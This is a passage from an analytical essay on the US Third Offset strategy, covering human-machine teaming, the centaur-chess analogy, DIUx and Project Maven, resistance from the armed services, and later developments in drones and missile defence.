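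Work's memory about the term is probably wrong. In *20YY*, he and Brimley had already written that America's "technological offset strategy" helped to win the Cold War. They had also presented atomic bombs and guided weapons as two alternatives to massed unguided fire, but had not described them as successive offsets. Kaminski probably contributed the idea of a sequence. This mattered politically because a "third" offset sounded like the continuation of two successes. Work said it gave him the narrative "hook" he needed.

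After learning that the White House planned to nominate him, Work met Kaminski, Perry and Andrew Marshall, the director of the Office of Net Assessment. They confirmed his existing fear that the United States would soon lose its technological superiority. Marshall's larger contribution came earlier, when his office sponsored the 20XX games. According to Grant, Work also learned from Perry's example that he could not order the Air Force to abandon its existing programs in favor of guided weapons, and had instead improved the technology step by step until the services wanted it.

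In their account of the second half of 2014, RAND's Gentile and colleagues write that a study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, "indelibly shaped" Work's thinking, but the study they cite is dated June 2016. Work may have heard early findings, or events from different years may have been conflated in the interviews. He may also have been thinking of the board's July 2012 report on autonomy, which he and Brimley cited in *20YY*. The 2016 study cannot be what first convinced him that autonomy was important, because he had already made autonomy central to *20YY* more than two years earlier.

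In October 2014, Robert Martinage of CSBA published *Toward a New Offset Strategy*, a competing proposal for using long-term American advantages to restore U.S. global power projection. He and Vickers had written the official report on the lessons of the 20XX games, so his proposal and *20YY* both drew on those games. This is another reason to doubt that the Third Offset had a single intellectual foundation. In a transcript published by Brookings (2016), the host introduces Work as "really the father" of the concept, which is fair if it means that he turned these ideas into policy.

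The strategy also departed from *20YY*. Work and Brimley predicted that robotic technology would spread so quickly that future opponents would have roughly similar forces, which would make it hard to exploit the technical advantage that an offset strategy requires. Work told Manea that the Third Offset was meant to restore American conventional superiority, but he also said that it probably wouldn't produce a lasting lead, because competitors could buy the same commercial technology. He wanted the United States to keep moving faster than they did. That is a reasonable response to the forecast in *20YY*, but it is a much more modest goal than Brimley's comparison with Perry's success suggested.

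There is little evidence that Brimley's essay influenced officials. His main advice was to define the military problem before choosing technology, but Grant says that Work had learned from the Second Offset to focus on a specific set of military challenges. Later policy could therefore match the essay without having been influenced by it. Brimley also mistakenly dated the LRRDPP to the late 1970s. Three months later, Work correctly dated it to 1973, so he did not take that part of the history from the essay. The clearest official interest came from Congress, which heard Brimley repeat his argument in December.

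Brimley's share of *20YY* is harder to measure. In the 2018 interview Work mentioned neither him nor the report, though Manea did not ask where the ideas came from. In its endnotes, *20YY* refers readers to a 2013 study by Brimley and two CNAS colleagues for the list of emerging technologies. It also cites an article on Asia that he co-wrote in September of that year for the danger of drones in a crisis. Endnotes are an imperfect guide to who contributed what, but these suggest that the warning about miscalculation owed a good deal to Brimley, who returned to crisis stability in his essay. None of Work's five lines of effort dealt directly with the danger of miscalculation. Work told Manea that American superiority would itself make the world more stable.

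## What did the strategy expect from AI, and what came of it?

Work expected human-machine teaming to renew American superiority. *20YY* had modelled the idea on "freestyle" chess, in which players may consult computers during a game. Chess players call a human-computer pair a "centaur", and defence writers soon adopted the term.

In the Department of Defense's November 2015 transcript *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work called human-machine collaboration and combat teaming the "big idea" of the strategy. In a 2005 chess tournament, two amateurs with three personal computers had beaten a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. Work thought this mattered more than the computer Deep Blue's much-publicized win over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

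The idea predates centaur chess. In *Man, the Machine, and War*, published in War on the Rocks, Adam Elkus traces it to the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 that people should set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. One of Licklider's examples was planning a battle.

### Five building blocks

Work divided the big idea into five parts and, a month later, gave military examples of each in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015).

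| Building block | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines | Reacts faster than a person can | Jamming equipment that works out how to counter an unfamiliar signal during the mission |
| Human-machine collaboration | Sorts information for a person who decides | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays data from all around the aircraft |
| Assisted human operations | Helps a person do a physical or tactical task | Wearable electronics and "combat apps" for infantry |
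| Human-machine combat teaming | Operates alongside a crewed vehicle | The Apache helicopter paired with the Gray Eagle drone |
| Network-enabled autonomous weapons | Keeps working when the enemy jams or hacks its links | A small guided bomb modified to fly without GPS |

Several of these needed little artificial intelligence. The Apache and Gray Eagle already flew together, and a bomb can navigate without GPS using older methods. Work also listed Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, under learning machines because it automatically holds fire on rockets that will land on open ground. But it can do that by calculating a trajectory, without learning anything.

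The new part was the network that would join the five. Work described a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One missile flies high, watches how the ships defend themselves and reports anything that isn't in its library. A learning machine suggests a response, the mission commander approves a change, and the next seven missiles carry new software. Work admitted that many in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could perfect such a network or protect it from attack.

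### Who decides to fire

Work said that only people should decide when to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks too fast for a person to handle, such as cyberattacks and incoming missiles.

A remark Work made to reporters after the November talk makes this distinction less clear. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* reported that he imagined a fighter pilot with four uncrewed wingmen. The pilot could tell one of them to scan a sector and launch a weapon if it did not receive a friendly identification signal. The machine would then choose which aircraft to attack under the pilot's rule. The pilot has made most of the decision if the order covers a small area for two minutes, but the machine makes most of it if the order covers a busy region for a day. In Eliason's (2017) *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, Work said that keeping people in these decisions was still "a debate we have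 to have".

In a later book chapter, *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work explained that the strategy's planners expected machines to make mistakes in combat, as people do. They wanted machines to decide faster than a person and no worse, so that American forces could keep up a faster pace than the enemy. But if the advantage comes from speed, a commander who waits for a person to approve each shot loses some of it to an enemy who doesn't wait.

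### Does the chess analogy hold?

In September 2015, Defense News quoted Work as saying that a person and a machine together will beat either one alone "70 percent of the time". He gave no source for the figure. In November, CNAS (2015) said that human-machine teams were the best at chess and "will be the best in combat as well".

The 2005 tournament is weak evidence for this. The grandmasters who competed could use computers too, so the result suggests that the amateurs were better at using them. Kasparov himself credited the amateurs' method of working with their machines more than their skill at chess.

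A person also adds less as the machine improves. Suppose a program finds the best move in 90 positions out of 100, and its human partner corrects half of its ten mistakes but also overrules 5% of its good choices. The partner gains 5 good moves and loses 4.5, so the team is slightly better than the program alone. If the program improves to 99 out of 100 and the partner's rates stay the same, the partner gains half a move and loses about five, so the team is now worse. These figures are only illustrative, but in general a partner helps only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

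The best chess programs have been far stronger than any grandmaster for years, and in games at normal speed, a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. RAND's *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* (2020) noted that AI had continued to change chess since Work made his comparison, and warned that there was little data on how it would change war.

War differs from chess in ways that support Work's case for human-machine teams. The rules are not fixed, forces are often hidden, and nobody can fight millions of practice wars against a real enemy. Work argued that automated systems rely on old data while a thinking opponent keeps changing strategy, so people may remain useful in command for much longer than they did in chess. This is a good argument, but the 2005 chess tournament can't be evidence for it because it depends on how war differs from chess.

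It also leaves open whether officers can tell when to overrule a machine. They will miss its errors if they trust it too much and reject good advice if they trust it too little. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found gaps in the research on trust in human-machine teams and warned that they could hold up progress. Elkus expected the same trouble because the software was "narrow and often brittle" and the people using it also had limits.

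### What the Pentagon built

Work ran the effort through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, a group of senior leaders that Hagel had announced in November 2014. It met about four times a year, and Work chaired it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in national intelligence. A working group called the Breakfast Club met twice a month at 8:30 in the morning to prepare the panel's business. Work's aide Bajraktari told Gentile and colleagues that about a third of the club's members believed in the strategy at the start, another third came because they were ordered to, and the rest were sceptics who wanted to know more.

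Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel as defense secretary, set up the best-known new office, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), in Silicon Valley in 2015. It copied some of its approach from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, but offered companies contracts instead of buying shares in them. DIUx started slowly, and Carter replaced its director with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity company. Under Shah, DIUx took an average of 60 days to get from a request to a signed contract.

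One early DIUx project was for Navy SEALs, who often lost the first person through a door. DIUx found five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who built a small drone that could map a room and locate the people in it. A second drone would first blow the door open. The contract cost $1.5 million. Shah told the RAND researchers that the purchase mattered mainly as proof that the Pentagon could buy things this way. That is a fair way to judge DIUx, but buying small drones faster falls far short of creating an offset against China.

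Carter had founded the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012, when he was deputy secretary, to find new uses for weapons the armed forces already had. The office adapted the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, so that it could also sink ships. Its budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. The Third Offset contributed to that growth, but the office was already two years old when the strategy began. Work dated the beginning of "third offset thinking" to the office's creation, before he and Brimley wrote *20YY*.

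Project Maven is the clearest example of the strategy putting AI to use. Work established it on 26 April 2017 to process video from American drones, at first for operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Analysts could not keep up with the footage, so Maven used machine learning to pick out objects for them to examine. This is human-machine collaboration in Work's sense, because the software sorts the footage to help a person decide.

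Google helped with Maven, but withdrew from further work after many of its employees protested in 2018 against taking part in what they called "the business of war". Gentile and colleagues find this ironic because the strategy depended on commercial firms, and its best-known AI project drove a leading one away. Maven continued without Google. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, took over much of it in 2023, and NATO bought a version from the software company Palantir in 2025.

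### Resistance and the end of the panel

The armed services resisted most, fearing that money for new technology would come out of brigades, squadrons and ships. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2015, told the RAND researchers that Work thought the services cared too much about the size of the force. Jim McCarthy, a retired officer who had worked on the Navy's budget, replied that the Navy agreed with the strategy's premises but had to operate the fleet it had, and could not pay for a redesign unless it was willing to "stop doing something".

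Both men had a point. Brimley had argued in *While We Can* that mass would matter again between equals, so the services had a reason beyond habit to want large numbers. The main disagreement was over whether those numbers should consist of existing ships and aircraft or cheaper machines that did not yet exist.

Other officials planned to wait until Work left. At a panel meeting in March 2015, Selva's predecessor, Admiral James Winnefeld, told them this was a mistake, but they were partly right. Work left in July 2017, and his successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel only once. The panel last met in June or July 2018, and the Breakfast Club also ended. However, Shanahan made DIUx permanent in August 2018 and dropped "Experimental" from its name.

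### Success by which measure?

Gentile and colleagues at RAND judge that the Third Offset changed how the Pentagon thought. In 2014 the White House avoided describing China as a potential adversary, but the 2018 National Defense Strategy named competition between states, ahead of terrorism, as the main concern of US security. It also listed AI and autonomy among the important technologies. The RAND researchers think the panel faded partly because its ideas had become official policy. They decline to say whether the strategy has offset Chinese and Russian strength, or ever will.

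The RAND researchers base the first judgement largely on interviews with people who ran the effort. The most useful source is Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon strategy official at the time, who said the department "could not have had" the 2018 document without the Third Offset. Work probably hastened the change, but Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea were pushing American officials the same way, and the researchers concede that the change might have come anyway.

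Hasik doubts that AI was the right choice for an offset, which should rest on something that the United States can do well and its rivals cannot. Commercial firms do much of the best work in AI, and China can buy or copy the results. A new technology can also help the side that is behind. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and gave Germany some hope of catching up. Hasik would put more effort into areas where the American lead was already clear, such as stealth aircraft, or where the benefit was easier to see, such as lasers against missiles.

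Work argued that the advantage would come from how people used the technology. In the 1930s every major power could have tanks, aircraft and radios. By 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, with better armour, but it had not put radios in them because it did not plan to use them for rapid manoeuvre. Scharre told Breaking Defense that software is easy to copy but people, training and doctrine are hard to replicate. Work added that authoritarian governments distrust their own soldiers and would automate too much. When an audience member pressed him, however, he would not promise a lasting American lead in people either.

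This reply is convincing about where an advantage would come from, and it makes the Pentagon's record look worse. Hasik found that little work had gone into the new organisations and doctrine the strategy called for, and Scharre thought American institutions were as much a weakness as American people were a strength. The Pentagon did pay for war games under the strategy, and by early 2017 a shared archive held the results of more than 250, but the strategy produced no equivalent of AirLand Battle before the panel closed.

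### China's own offset

In *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game*, a 2019 CNAS report, Work and Greg Grant argued that China had been pursuing its own offset strategy, aimed at taking apart American battle networks, since the 1991 war against Iraq. On this account, China's strategy began more than 20 years before the Third Offset, so it was not a response to it. Work's later chapter adds that the Chinese military now sees AI as a way to overtake the United States.

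In *Shapes, Part II*, Pietrucha (2019), an Air Force colonel, found this diagnosis convincing but disliked the remedy, which he saw as more technology and more money. He thought it foolish to fight within about 1,500 nautical miles of the Chinese coast, where missiles could wreck the four American fighter bases in Japan and Korea. China depends on imported energy and raw materials that pass through narrow straits. The United States could cut these off from farther away, and this geographic advantage would last, unlike a lead in software.

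He accepts that American forces would have to move closer to defend treaty partners. This is a large exception because Japan, South Korea and the Philippines all lie inside the zone and are the main reason for American forces to be there. A distant blockade might win a long war, but it would not stop an invasion in the first weeks, and Work wanted his strategy to deter that kind of invasion.

### The return of mass

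The war in Ukraine has tested two of Work and Brimley's predictions, the return of mass and the excessive cost of missile defence.

The first expectation has held up well. Karako observes in *The Enduring Role of Fires on the Modern Battlefield* that virtually all rockets now have some kind of guidance. Both armies in Ukraine use enormous numbers of small drones to find and attack each other. As *20YY* forecast, they have increased their numbers with uncrewed machines cheap enough to lose. *20YY* was less accurate about autonomy. Soldiers still steer most of these drones by remote control, so a larger drone force needs more operators and saves less labour than a swarm under one commander would. The Third Offset did not cause any of this, as the armies built their fleets largely from commercial parts and, in Russia's case, Iranian designs.

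The Pentagon made its own attempt at mass in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced Replicator. The plan was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years for about $500 million a year. According to press reports, only hundreds were delivered by the deadline. Replicator is linked to Work's strategy through the former DIUx, which managed much of the program.

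In August 2025 the Air Force also began flying the first of a new type of uncrewed combat jet, the YFQ-42A, which it wants to send into battle beside crewed fighters. The jet closely resembles the wingmen Work described ten years earlier. The resemblance alone doesn't show that he was responsible, since the cost of crewed fighters and the growth of China's air defences were reason enough for the Air Force to want one.

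### The price of stopping a missile

Missile defence has worked better than one might expect from the cost argument. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night, and Israel, the United States and their partners stopped nearly all of them. A defender may sensibly spend $20 million to $30 million on two interceptors, as in Work and Brimley's example, to stop a missile that would otherwise destroy an airbase. But the defender can run out of interceptors if the attacks continue. Karako reports that air defences and long-range missiles have consistently been Ukraine's top two aid requests.

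Work anticipated this in September 2015, when he called for cheaper ways to break up missile salvos, including lasers, electromagnetic railguns and high-speed shells fired from ordinary guns. The Navy stopped developing its railgun in 2021. StrategyPage's *Missile Defense Agency Seeks Low-Cost Interceptor* reported that the Pentagon's missile-defence agency was still looking for an affordable interceptor in 2025 and would accept worse performance for a much lower price. The agency wanted to be able to fire four or five cheap interceptors at a target instead of two expensive ones.

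The trade could be worthwhile. If each of two expensive interceptors has an 80% chance of hitting, at least one will hit 96% of the time. Four cheaper ones give the same protection if each has about a 55% chance, and five do so at about 48%. Compared with Work and Brimley's example, the four would save money only if each cost less than $5 million to $7.5 million. The calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fools one might fool them all, making the extra shots useless.

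President Trump's Golden Dome program includes a far more expensive approach, in which satellites would ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, modelled how many satellites the United States would need against different countries' missiles and what they would cost. A satellite in low orbit spends most of its time too far from the launch site to intercept a missile, so the defender must buy many for each one in position when a missile launches. The attacker can choose where and when to launch, and can save up missiles to fire together.
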